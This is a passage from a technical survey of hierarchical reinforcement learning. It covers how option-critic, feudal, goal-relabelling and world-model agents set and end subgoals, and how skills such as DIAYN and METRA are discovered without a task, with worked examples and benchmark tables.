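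Restoring exploration removed most of the need for backup options. When Liu and Jing made the agent take a random action 10% of the time in the second half of training, a single option needed 55 steps instead of 307, about the same as eight options without the extra exploration. The single option improved in all 350 runs. This is strong evidence about option-critic in a small grid, where they could calculate which actions were right, but the evidence from larger problems is weaker. In their two continuous versions of the four rooms, which used neural networks, one option also did much better with more exploration, but the effect of learned termination varied too much to show a consistent direction.

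### Charging the agent for switching

The simplest remedy for shrinking options is to make switching expensive. Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01 to the advantage in their Atari experiments. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, developed this into a deliberation cost, η, which the agent pays whenever an option ends. The termination gradient becomes

E[−∂β(s′, o)/∂ϑ × (A(s′, o) + η)].

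With η = 0.02, the three options in the earlier example have scores of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.04, so training makes the first two last longer and the third stop sooner. With η = 0.1, all three scores are positive, and the agent may stay with the worst option. Setting η too high therefore lets a single option take over, while setting it too low leaves options short.

Harb and colleagues justify the penalty η by the computation needed to choose an option. A longer option spreads this penalty over more steps. If η is 0.02 and γ is 0.99, an option that continues with probability 0.9 at each step incurs an average penalty of about 0.002 per step, compared with 0.02 for one that stops after every step.

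In Atari games, options trained without a cost quickly came to stop at every step. With a cost, they lasted longer, and in the maze game *Amidar* they stopped mainly at intersections. Harb and colleagues tried nine settings, which differed in the size of the cost and in whether the agent considered future switching costs as well as the immediate one. The final scores varied widely:

| Game | No cost | Lowest score with a cost | Highest score with a cost |
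|---|---|---|---|
| *Amidar* | 512 | 285 | 880 |
| *Asterix* | 1,950 | 700 | 8,700 |
| *Breakout* | 395 | 182 | 430 |
| *Hero* | 2,625 | 0 | 20,100 |

One setting, a switching penalty of 0.02 that ignored future switches, beat having no penalty in all four games. But the right size depends on each environment's rewards, so somebody has to tune it. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) proposes that the agent learn a separate penalty for each state and option, which avoids assuming that the penalty should be the same everywhere.

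### Changing what counts as a good place to stop

Harutyunyan and colleagues removed the task's reward from the termination decision altogether. Their termination critic still trains each option's policy on the task's reward, but trains its termination function to make the final state predictable. It minimises the entropy

H(X | o) = −Σ p(x | o) log p(x | o),

where p(x | o) is the probability that option o ends in state x. An option that ends equally often in four different states has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that always ends in the same state has an entropy of 0.

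This objective assumes that a good option ends in a small region. That suits reaching a place better than a skill such as walking, which may be useful anywhere. The objective also doesn't specify which place to reach, because any single final state gives an entropy of 0. In a small test problem, the algorithm tended to choose the state the agent visited most.

In the four-rooms environment, with a goal that moved among eight locations, the termination critic learned better than option-critic with a deliberation cost. Its options usually stopped in small, distinct regions, while option-critic's tended to stop everywhere or nowhere, so penalizing switches did not reliably prevent either failure. However, the termination critic's objective makes sense only if every option eventually stops, and Harutyunyan and colleagues had no general way to ensure this.

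*Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) uses another objective to encourage options to stop in states where the available options behave differently. The choice of option matters more in those states, but the method depends on the assumption that differences in behaviour are useful for the task.

### Sharing experience and detecting changes

Klissarov and Precup address the rich-get-richer effect by updating every relevant option after each step, including those that are not running. They weight each update by the probability that the agent would have been using that option:

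p(o | s, o₀) = β(s, o₀) μ(o | s) + (1 − β(s, o₀)) 1[o = o₀].

Here o₀ is the option that was running when the agent arrived in s, μ is the high-level policy, and the last term is 1 if o is o₀ and 0 otherwise. Suppose o₀ stops with probability 0.4 and the high-level policy then picks between two options, o₀ and one other, with equal probability. Then o₀ gets a weight of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the other option gets 0.2, so both can learn from the same step.

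This helps only if the current option has some chance of stopping. If that chance, β, is 0, the other option's weight is also 0, and an option that has already taken over will still get all the experience. Sharing experience can also make the options more alike, so Klissarov and Precup let the designer set how often the agent updates all of them. They report better performance and data efficiency in tasks ranging from grids to robot control and visual navigation.

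A more recent remedy, from Arumugam, Fan and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series*, looks for moments when the agent's situation changes abruptly. It works in several steps:

1. The algorithm marks possible change points where the agent's prediction error spikes or its reward jumps.
2. A neural network learns to recognise such moments from the recent sequence of states, actions and rewards.
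3. Training pushes the options to stop at the changes the network detects.
4. The algorithm divides past experience at these points, groups similar segments, and trains each option to imitate one group before reinforcement learning continues.

Another term in the training objective encourages the options to behave differently from one another. In the four rooms, the method took 36% fewer steps on average than ordinary option-critic with four options, and 32% fewer with eight. In the 200 episodes after the goal moved, it took about 65% fewer. In *Pinball*, where the agent guides a ball through obstacles, it reached a reward of about 9,500, compared with about 8,500 for option-critic both with and without a deliberation cost.

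Arumugam and colleagues added all these components together, so better stopping points alone may not explain the gains. The method also assumes that an abrupt change is a good time to make a new decision. The researchers acknowledge that their signals may be unreliable in very random environments, where a large prediction error may be due to chance.

### Subgoals that respect the reward

All of these remedies add some preference that the task's reward does not contain. Richard Sutton, one of the originators of options, and a later group of colleagues made the added preference an explicit subgoal in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Each subgoal is a feature to attain, meaning a number computed from the state, such as 1 in a doorway and 0 elsewhere. If an option stops in state s′ after k steps, its objective is in essence the average of

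R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏ[V(s′) + b x(s′)].

The R terms are the task's own rewards along the way, V(s′) is the return the agent expects afterwards, x is the feature, and b is the size of the bonus for attaining it. An eigenoption, by contrast, ignores the task's rewards. Option-critic includes them but has no feature for each option to aim at.

Suppose reaching the doorway earns a bonus of 1, and the agent can get there by a short route that loses 3 in task reward or a longer one that loses none. If we ignore discounting and assume that V is the same at both ends, the option takes the longer route. If the short route is the only one, the option does not go to the doorway when the bonus is 1, but it does when the bonus is 5. How far the subgoal respects the task's reward therefore depends on the size of the bonus, and there is no guarantee that the agent will never sacrifice reward to reach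 a feature.

This objective also removes the comparison with other options that made option-critic's options become shorter. An option stops when stopping is worth more than continuing towards its feature, regardless of whether another option looks slightly better. The 2022 paper reports that these options were more useful for planning than eigenoptions, shortest-path options to bottlenecks, or options from option-critic.

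Reward-respecting subtasks are also central to OaK, short for "options and knowledge", Sutton's proposal for an agent that learns entirely from its own experience. The agent would construct features, set itself a subtask for each of the most useful ones, and learn an option for each subtask. It would then learn to predict where each option leads and how much reward it brings, and use these predictions to plan. The results would help it decide which features to keep and which new ones to build. People would write only the rule that turns a feature into a subgoal. OaK remains a proposal, partly because researchers lack reliable methods for constructing good features while an agent continues to learn.

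## What happens when one network sets goals for another?

Option-critic trains the whole agent on the task's reward and gives its options no objectives of their own. In other systems, one part of the agent sets subgoals for another, an approach that goes back to Dayan and Hinton's feudal hierarchy. Later systems of this kind use neural networks for both parts. Their high-level policy outputs a subgoal as a list of numbers, so it can select from an enormous or infinite range of subgoals instead of a designer's short list.

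### Reward hiding and information hiding

Dayan and Hinton's hierarchy uses two principles, one of which is reward hiding. A manager rewards its sub-manager for completing the task it was assigned, even if this doesn't help with the manager's own task. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup and its high-level policy wrongly sends it to the cupboard. The low-level policy gets its full reward for reaching the cupboard, and nothing if it misses the cupboard but happens to find the cup. The low-level policy can therefore learn to get around the room while the high-level policy is still making poor choices.

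Information hiding keeps each level's learning problem small by limiting the information that level receives. A manager receives only as much detail about the environment as it needs to set tasks. Its sub-manager has no access to the task the manager was given, and the level above the manager has no access to the tasks the manager passed down.

In a maze of 32 × 32 squares, the feudal system at first learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning because it had to learn not to attempt impossible commands, but later it learned much faster. Dayan and Hinton saw a similar pattern after they moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune the learning settings and advised care in interpreting the results.

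They also pointed out two drawbacks of the design. Each sub-manager has to learn every task its manager could set, useful or not. And if the agent's future depends on details that a manager doesn't receive, the manager's problem is no longer Markov and may be impossible to solve.

### Goals as directions

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the idea with neural networks. Their agent, FuN, turns each screen image into a latent state s, a vector in a learned space. The high-level policy outputs a goal g in the same space, but the goal is a direction and not a destination. The subgoal reward measures how well the agent's recent movement matches the directions it was following:

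(1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i from 1 to c, with c = 10.

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the latent state moves from (1, 1) to (4, 5), the change is (3, 4), and its cosine with the goal (1, 0) is 3/5 = 0.6. A change twice as large in the same direction also scores 0.6, so the goal specifies a direction but not a distance. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that a low-level policy can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also apply in many places, as when the agent swims up for air in *Seaquest*.

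The high-level policy learns from the task's reward alone, using the gradient

A × ∇ cos(sₜ₊c − sₜ, gₜ),

where A is the amount by which the return exceeded the agent's estimate. If things went better than expected after the agent moved in some direction, training turns the goal towards that direction. This assumes that the low-level policy will end up moving roughly where the goal points, and the subgoal reward trains it to do so. The high-level policy outputs a new goal at every step, and the low-level policy acts on the sum of the recent ones, so its instructions change gradually.

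FuN only partly follows reward hiding, because its low-level policy receives the task's reward as well as the subgoal reward. A version whose low-level policy received only the subgoal reward did worse.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, FuN solved the first room in under 200 million training steps, compared with over 300 million for a flat agent with a memory. Two of its subgoals roughly matched locations that other researchers had specified by hand, a ladder and a key. In *Frostbite*, it beat the other agents by a factor of seven, but in *Seaquest* and *Breakout* a flat agent that gave more weight to immediate rewards did best. The learning curves average the best five of 100 runs with randomly chosen settings, so they show the design's potential rather than its typical performance. Shortening the horizon from ten steps to one did less harm than most of the changes Vezhnevets and colleagues tried.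 As with option-critic, some of the benefit evidently came from something other than longer decisions.

### Why old experience misleads the high-level policy

FuN learns from fresh experience and then discards it. Off-policy methods store experience and reuse it many times, so they need much less interaction with the environment. But when two policies learn together, the high-level policy's stored experience goes out of date.

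For example, a robot on a straight track might have a high-level policy that sets a goal every two steps. The robot receives a reward of 10 if it passes the 2.5-metre mark in those two steps. Early in training, the high-level policy sets a goal 4 metres ahead, but the untrained low-level policy takes two steps of half a metre. The robot stops at 1 metre and receives no reward. Later, the low-level policy has learned to cover half the remaining distance at each step. Given the same goal, the robot moves 2 metres, then 1 more, and receives the reward.

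The same goal, set from the same starting state, now leads to a different outcome. If the agent's memory holds nine early attempts for every recent one, the average recorded reward for this goal is 1, although the goal is now worth 10. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, because the rules that the high-level policy is trying to learn keep changing. The low-level policy is affected too, because the selection of goals it is given keeps changing.

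Dayan and Hinton's system avoided some of this by updating a manager's values only when the levels below had carried out its command. This discarded every failed attempt, and later systems tried to make use of those failures.

### Relabelling past goals

In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) kept the old experience but changed the goals attached to it. In their system, HIRO, a goal is a desired change in the robot's raw position readings, including those of its limbs. The subgoal reward is the usual negative distance to the target.

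The high-level policy sets a new goal every c steps. In between, a fixed formula adjusts the goal as the robot moves, so that the destination stays the same. Because the goal space needs no training, the low-level policy gets a useful reward from the start.

Before HIRO reuses a stored segment, it looks for the goal that would make the current low-level policy most likely to take the recorded actions. It compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change the robot achieved, and eight random goals near that change. It picks the candidate with the smallest sum of squared differences between the recorded actions and those the current policy would choose at the recorded positions, given that goal.

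In the early attempt on the track, both recorded steps were 0.5 metres. Given a 4-metre goal, the current low-level policy would take a step of 2 metres at the start and one of 1.75 metres at the half-metre mark, so the squared differences from the recorded steps add up to 3.81. Given a 1-metre goal, it would take steps of 0.5 and 0.25 metres, and the squared differences add up to 0.06. Of these two goals, HIRO would therefore store the attempt with the 1-metre goal and no reward, which roughly matches what the current policy would do if given that goal.

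Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. In Ant Push, the robot has to push a block aside to reach its target. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a gap and walk across the block. They report that the agent learned such tasks from a few million steps, equivalent to a few days of real time.

### Treating the outcome as the goal

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Andrew Levy and colleagues, 2017) introduced hierarchical actor-critic (HAC), which can have more than two levels. A goal is a state to reach. Each level makes up to H attempts at its goal. Every level except the lowest makes each attempt by setting a subgoal for the level below.

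When the agent misses a subgoal, HAC stores the attempt as if the high-level policy had chosen the state the agent actually reached. The early attempt on the track is stored as a 1-metre goal that moved the robot 1 metre. The high-level policy therefore learns as if the low-level policy always succeeded, and these records don't become misleading as the low-level policy improves. HAC also stores copies of an attempt with a different task goal, so that the agent can learn even from reaching the wrong place.

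These records never show a missed subgoal, so a high-level policy trained only on them would not learn to avoid impossible subgoals. HAC therefore tests some subgoals by having the lower levels act without the random variation they normally use to explore. If they still miss the subgoal, the high-level policy receives a penalty and no credit for anything that happens afterwards. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) describes a two-level version that also combines testing with hindsight.

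### What these corrections leave out

HIRO's relabelling is approximate. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) points out that the current low-level policy can't exactly reproduce the old actions, so it may not pass through the recorded states, and the errors accumulate. Given a 1-metre goal, the robot on the track would now stop at 0.75 metres. The paper uses a learned model of the environment to narrow this gap.

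Liu and Jing (2026) raise a different objection in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-policy Subgoal Value Learning*. Once HIRO has relabelled the attempt on the track, the record provides no direct information about the 4-metre goal, the one the high-level policy needs to re-evaluate. They trained 16 agents with a version of this relabelling, and only 27.9% of the relabelled training examples kept their original subgoal.

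They also show why HAC's correction is limited to tasks whose reward does not depend on the route. Two low-level policies might reach the same place after collecting rewards of 1 and 10, and replacing the intended subgoal with the final state does not make those experiences equivalent.

Their own method, HTB, relies on the fact that the environment's response to an elementary action doesn't depend on the goal behind it. A stored step therefore stays valid however much the low-level policy changes. HTB learns the value of taking action a with t steps left until the next choice of subgoal:

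Qₜ(s, g, a) = E[r + Vₜ₋₁(s′, g)] if t > 1, and E[r + γV_H(s′, g′)] if t = 1.

Here g is a fixed destination, g′ is the next subgoal and H is the full interval between subgoals. The value of a subgoal, Vₜ(s, g), is Qₜ for the action that the current low-level policy would take. To re-evaluate the 4-metre goal, the agent can use any stored step of about 2 metres, whatever the goal was at the time. If it has stored no such steps, it has to rely on the network to generalise.

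Over five runs of 10 million steps each, HTB succeeded in 32.8% of attempts at Ant Fall, compared with 9.6% for HIRO. On Ant Push, HTB succeeded in 14.0% and HIRO in none, but the uncertainty is large enough that there may be no real difference. HTB still uses relabelling for part of its training, but in 60 of 64 configurations on the simpler Reacher tasks, average success was higher without relabelling.

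### Training inside a learned model

Director, from Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, avoids training its policies on stored experience. It uses that experience to learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. It then trains both policies on imagined trajectories, which it generates with their current versions:

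1. The world model compresses what the agent has observed into a state of 1,024 numbers.
2. A second network, the goal autoencoder, compresses each state into a code with eight positions and eight possible values for each, which allows about 16.8 million codes.
3. Every eight steps, the high-level policy chooses a code, and the autoencoder expands it into a goal of 1,024 numbers.
4. The low-level policy acts to make the agent's state match the goal.

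Director needs no relabelling because its imagined trajectories always reflect what the low-level policy can currently do. But the two policies still change together, and the imagined outcomes are only as accurate as the world model.

Its subgoal reward is

(g · s′)/m²,

where m is the length of the longer of the two vectors. For the goal (3, 4), the state (3, 4) earns 1. The states (6, 8) and (1.5, 2) point in the same direction but earn only 0.5, so, unlike in FuN, the low-level policy has to match the goal's length as well as its direction.

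Hafner and colleagues also restored reward hiding, so Director's low-level policy normally receives only the subgoal reward. They argued that earlier systems such as FuN had shown limited success, and that giving the task's reward to the low-level policy made it unclear what the high-level policy contributed. Director's high-level policy receives the task's reward and a smaller bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, meaning those the autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

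Director's main test was four mazes for the simulated ant. Earlier versions of the task, including HIRO's, gave the agent its coordinates and rewarded it for getting closer to the goal. Hafner and colleagues gave the agent only a first-person camera image and readings from the robot's body, and rewarded it only at the goal. Over five runs, Director learned to reach the goal reliably in all four mazes. DreamerV2, a flat agent with the same kind of world model, succeeded only in the smallest. Plan2Explore, a flat agent with a bonus for exploration, made some progress in that maze but often flipped the robot over.

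In another test, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order and received no reward until it had completed the sequence. Director learned the task with three to six pads, while Plan2Explore struggled with five and failed with six. Director also learned many Atari games and control tasks when its low-level policy didn't receive the task's reward, but it matched DreamerV2 overall only when the low-level policy received that reward too.

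Further experiments showed that these results depended on more than the hierarchy. Director needed the exploration bonus in the ant maze. Giving the bonus to the low-level policy as well made the leg movements too chaotic. When the high-level policy had to choose all 1,024 numbers directly, it did surprisingly well in some environments but failed where rewards were rarest. Hafner and colleagues left a fuller explanation of why Director works to future research.

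The world model can turn Director's goals into images, which may help with an audit. In one maze, the goals led the agent to a purple wall, then to the reward object, then to the brown wall behind it. In *Pong*, the high-level policy set a goal that showed a higher score on the scoreboard, and the low-level policy had to learn how to win the points. So a goal can be easy to read but specify almost none of the behaviour needed to reach it.

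### Learning a hierarchy from recorded data

Seohong Park and colleagues' *HIQL* (2023) learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. It first estimates how good each state is for reaching each goal. The high-level policy then learns to output a subgoal, which is a latent vector for the state a fixed number of steps further along a recorded trajectory. Training gives more weight to examples that made good progress towards the final goal. The low-level policy learns in a similar way which recorded actions lead towards the subgoal.

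The high-level policy learns from states reached in fixed recordings, so improvements in the low-level policy can't make that data misleading. But this training doesn't check whether the low-level policy can reach the subgoals it will receive.

Latent goals also raise the question of what the vector should contain. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) propose describing a goal by how long it takes to get there from every other state. In the seven-state graph with two rooms, the doorway D would be (2, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 2) and the far corner G would be (4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0). They prove that this description is enough for an optimal goal-reaching policy, and that it leaves out irrelevant differences between images of the same situation, provided that no image could come from two situations. A neural network approximation improved performance across 20 simulated tasks, but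 the method is not hierarchical. For hierarchies, Nachum and colleagues, who developed HIRO, later proved a bound on how much return an agent can lose by choosing goals in a learned space.

The five designs compare as follows:

| System | Goal | Subgoal reward | Time span of a goal | What trains the high-level policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuN | Direction in a learned space | Cosine similarity, plus the task's reward | 10 steps, with a new goal at every step | Task reward |
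| HIRO | Change in raw position readings | Negative distance | Fixed number of steps | Task reward, with relabelled goals |
| HAC | State to reach | Penalty until success | Until success, or H attempts | Goal-reaching reward, with hindsight |
| Director | Code for a learned state | Match in direction and length | 8 steps | Task reward and novelty bonus, in imagined trajectories |
| HIQL | Vector for a later state in the data | None; weighted imitation | Fixed number of steps ahead | Recorded trajectories, weighted by progress |

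### Preferring predictable subgoals

Relabelling corrects the high-level policy's experience after it is collected. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) instead encourages the policy to choose subgoals with predictable outcomes. In the paper's example, a robot can reach both a narrow doorway and a nearby hallway junction, but it reaches the junction more consistently. S3 favours the junction, while a method that only rules out unreachable subgoals would treat the two alike.

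S3 trains a network to predict where the agent will be c steps after it receives a subgoal. Srivastava and Jerath call these longer transitions the coarse dynamics. The network can represent several distinct outcomes, such as a block that fills the gap and one that jams. The spread of the predicted positions, Ψ, is the sum of the variances of their coordinates. S3 defines Φ = −βΨ and changes the high-level policy's reward to

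r + γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g).

With β = 0.1 and γ close to 1, switching from a subgoal with a spread of 4 to one with a spread of 1 adds about 0.3, and switching back subtracts about the same amount. These adjustments largely cancel over an episode, so Srivastava and Jerath argue that they speed up learning without changing which high-level policy is best. If this is right, a well-trained agent should still choose an unpredictable subgoal when it brings a higher return.

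They compared S3 with HIRO and with HRAC, a method that restricts subgoals to states the agent can reach within a set number of steps. The percentages of successful attempts, with standard errors, come from five runs of 5 million steps each:

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4 ± 5.4 | 5.9 ± 5.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Ant Push | 18.6 ± 10.7 | 13.4 ± 10.1 | 18.0 ± 18.0 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7 ± 2.4 | 79.0 ± 6.7 | 83.2 ± 3.9 |

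Only the improvement on Ant Fall is clear. Srivastava and Jerath also claim a smaller gain on Ant Push, but the differences there are well within the margin of error. They expected little benefit in Ant Maze, where the robot's movements are already fairly predictable.

### Where training still fails

Tasks with irreversible mistakes remain difficult. In Ant Push, a push from the wrong side permanently blocks the route, and in Ant Fall, a badly placed block ends the attempt. Even the best methods in these 2026 comparisons failed most attempts at both tasks.

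Results also vary greatly between runs. HRAC's average success rate on Ant Push over five runs is 18%, and its standard error is also 18%. This can happen only if one run succeeded about 90% of the time and the other four never did.

HIRO's record is similarly uneven. Nachum and colleagues reported in 2018 that it adequately solved tasks of this kind, but in the 2026 comparisons it succeeded in less than 10% of attempts at Ant Fall. On Ant Push, it succeeded in 13.4% of attempts in one comparison and none in the other, which used twice as many training steps. The training set-ups may differ, so the comparisons are not exact replications, but the results suggest that success depends heavily on implementation and reward details.

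Most of these systems also fix the interval between subgoals in advance, which is another weakness. In Ant Maze, S3 worked best with a new subgoal every 10 steps, and training became unstable at 50 or more. Hafner and colleagues suggest that Director might do better on tasks that need precise timing if it could switch goals as soon as it reached the current one. Director's goals also describe a complete state, so the high-level policy can't specify only the part that matters.

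There is also no general guarantee that the two policies will converge when they learn together. Liu and Jing list convergence during joint training as an open problem, and their equations apply while both policies stay fixed.

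## Can an agent find useful skills before it has a task?

In most of the systems in the previous section, the high-level policy learns from the task's reward. If that reward is very rare, or if nobody has chosen a task yet, the agent needs another basis for preferring some behaviours to others. Researchers have given agents objectives that don't depend on a task, such as learning behaviours that are easy to tell apart or reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent can practise on these objectives first and reuse what it has learned when it is given a task.

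### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future. Its definition uses mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty (entropy, H) about another. Klissarov and colleagues define the n-step empowerment of a state as

max over p(a) of [H(s′) − H(s′ | a)],

where a is a sequence of n actions, s′ is the state where the sequence ends, and p(a) is the probability that the agent picks each sequence. The first entropy is high if the agent could end up in many different states. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the agent has picked its actions. A television showing random static adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't increase empowerment.

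If every move succeeds, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n moves. In the seven-state graph from earlier, the doorway D has two neighbours, so its one-step empowerment is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while C has three neighbours and a one-step empowerment of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The order changes with two moves. From D the agent can reach A, B, F or G, or return to D, which gives ln 5 ≈ 1.61, while from any other state it can reach only four states. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore prefer the doorway only if it looks two moves ahead rather than one.

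A fixed sequence of actions makes a poor skill because the agent can't react to what happens along the way. Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC, 2016) replaced fixed sequences with skills that can react, each identified by a label z. It maximised the mutual information between the label and the state where the skill ended.

### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, applied the same idea to every state the agent visits, instead of only the last one. Their method, DIAYN, trains a policy and a classifier together:

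1. At the start of an episode, the agent picks a skill z at random and follows it until the episode ends.
2. At each step, the classifier estimates the probability q(z | s) that this skill produced the current state.
3. The agent receives the reward ln q(z | s) − ln p(z), where p(z) is the probability of picking the skill in the first place.
4. Training improves the classifier's guesses and adjusts the policy to collect more of this reward.

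The reward comes from a broader objective:

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S).

Here I is mutual information, and S, A and Z stand for the state, action and skill. The first term is high when the states reveal which skill is running. The second favours varied actions. The third penalises skills that differ only in their actions, because an action with no effect on the environment is of little use. Writing each mutual information as a difference between two entropies gives

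[H(Z) − H(Z | S)] + H(A | S) − [H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z)] = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z).

The last term rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible, and the learning algorithm handles it with a separate bonus. The other two terms equal the average of ln p(z | s) − ln p(z), where p(z | s) is the true probability that skill z produced state s. The agent can't compute this probability exactly, so it uses the classifier's estimate q. An inaccurate estimate always lowers the average, so the average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information. Improving the classifier brings the bound closer to the true value.

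With eight equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/8. A classifier that guesses at random gives a reward of ln(1/8) − ln(1/8) = 0, and a perfect one gives ln 1 − ln(1/8) = ln 8 ≈ 2.08. A robot whose eight skills walk in eight directions can therefore get about 2.08 per step. A robot that stands still and holds one joint at a slightly different angle for each skill gets the same reward if the classifier can tell the angles apart.

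Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that skills can be distinguishable without being meaningfully different. They relied on the bonus for random actions to push the skills apart, since a skill that moves randomly needs space to avoid another skill's states. They calculated that the best arrangement in an open grid divides the squares evenly, with each skill wandering over its own share. The bonus also favours short borders between these areas, so the borders tend to fall at bottlenecks.

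With this method, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" robot learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along curves, but not in a straight line. In some standard tasks, one of the skills already solved the task, although the agent had never received the task's reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a high-level policy to choose among the finished skills. The cheetah had to jump hurdles, and the ant had to visit five waypoints in order, with a reward only at each waypoint. The hierarchical agents did better than several flat ones on both tasks. In a separate experiment without a hierarchy, the researchers took the best skill for each of three standard tasks and trained it further on the task's reward. These agents learned faster than agents that started from scratch, but the researchers did not count the experience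 used to learn the skills. They assumed that this experience was freely available or that many later tasks would benefit from it.

DIAYN also keeps the probability of picking each skill fixed. VIC learned these probabilities and soon picked only a handful of skills, because the more distinctive ones got more practice. Option-critic can fail in a similar way when the agent ends up using mostly one option.

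### Measuring distance in steps

Mutual information depends on how reliably the skills differ, regardless of how far apart they are. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) adds temporal distance, the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. This distance doesn't depend on how the agent represents a state, so it also makes sense for camera images, where a tiny movement may change the pixels a lot.

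METRA trains a network φ that gives each state a position in a learned space, and each skill z is a direction in that space. The reward is

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

subject to the condition that states one step apart are at most 1 apart in the learned space. Two states can therefore never be further apart in that space than the number of steps between them.

The rewards in an episode add up to the change from the first state to the last, measured in the direction z, because the intermediate positions cancel. If z has length 1, a robot that stays within two steps of its starting state can collect at most 2, even if it twitches for 500 steps. A robot that keeps moving away for 50 steps can collect up to 50.

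The reward has the same form as an eigenoption's, with φ in place of the eigenvector. In the seven-state graph, a one-dimensional φ can assign the states the values (0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4). The skill z = 1 then leads to F or G, and z = −1 leads to A or B, the same far ends that the first eigenoptions reach.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA learned to move both a four-legged robot and a humanoid in various directions from camera images. DIAYN's skills covered little ground. Methods that only sought new states mostly produced chaotic movements, because a robot can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere. The researchers then froze each method's skills and trained a high-level policy to use them on five tasks. METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results.

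Four of the five environments tested locomotion, which suits an objective that rewards getting far away. The floors in the image-based locomotion tests were also coloured so the agent could work out its position. Another limitation is that distances in the learned space are the same in both directions. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 20 steps to climb back, φ can place the two states at most 1 apart, so METRA gives little reward for the drop or the climb.

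Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, dispute the idea that METRA succeeds because it abandons mutual information. They treat METRA's condition on distances as a limit on the average squared step, and show that the objective for training φ then approximates a lower bound on mutual information. In their analysis, the policy's reward is also a mutual-information objective, but without a term that discourages exploration. They used this analysis to design a simpler method, contrastive successor features, which performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. The twitching robot is therefore a problem with DIAYN's particular reward, and researchers can address it without giving up mutual information.

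### What these skills can provide for later tasks

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studied what an agent gains from skills that maximise mutual information perfectly. It represented each policy by the share of time the policy spends in each state, counting later time less. In an environment with three states, a policy might be the point (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides and corners.

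If rewards depend only on the state, a policy's return is proportional to the sum, over all states, of each state's reward times the share of time the policy spends there. This sum always reaches its maximum at a corner of the shape formed by all achievable time shares, so every task has a best policy at a corner. Each corner is also the best policy for some task. Maximising mutual information puts the skills at corners because it spreads them as far as possible from their average, so each skill is the best policy for at least one task.

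But the skills cover few of the corners. At the optimum, every skill is equally far from the average of all the skills. With |S| states, it takes |S| numbers to specify that average and the common distance, and each skill adds one equation those numbers must satisfy. Barring geometric coincidences, there can be at most |S| different skills, and giving the agent more skill labels only produces duplicates. With |A| actions, there can be as many as |A| to the power |S| corners. For 10 states and four actions, that means at most 10 skills for up to 1,048,576 corners.

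This rules out a library that contains the best policy for every task. The limitation matters most if the agent has to pick one skill and follow it for the whole task. A high-level policy that switches between skills can produce many more behaviours, but in each state it can still only take actions that at least one of its skills would take there.

Eysenbach and colleagues also proved a more favourable result about an agent that starts with some distribution of time over states and then adapts to a task. Its penalty is the reward it still loses after adapting, plus how much its distribution has changed, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one. Starting from the average distribution of the skills keeps the worst-case penalty across tasks as low as possible.

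For example, suppose an agent can spend all its time in any one of three states, and each of its three skills stays in a different state. The skills' average state distribution is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If a task gives a very large reward in one state, the penalty for moving there completely is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. For an agent that started at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the penalty could be ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

The proof assumes that the agent can change its distribution directly and exactly. A real agent has to collect data and adjust the weights of a neural network, and the best starting point for that process may be different. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation somewhat unrealistic.

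### Novelty as a source of subgoals

Another approach is to choose subgoals in places that are new to the agent. A common measure of novelty is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state. The first visit scores 1 and the hundredth scores 0.1. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so a neural network estimates a comparable score by treating similar images as repeat visits.

A flat agent can use novelty as an extra reward, but once the novelty wears off, it has no separate skill for getting back to what it found. If the agent instead makes the novel state a subgoal, it learns an option for returning there and can explore further from there.

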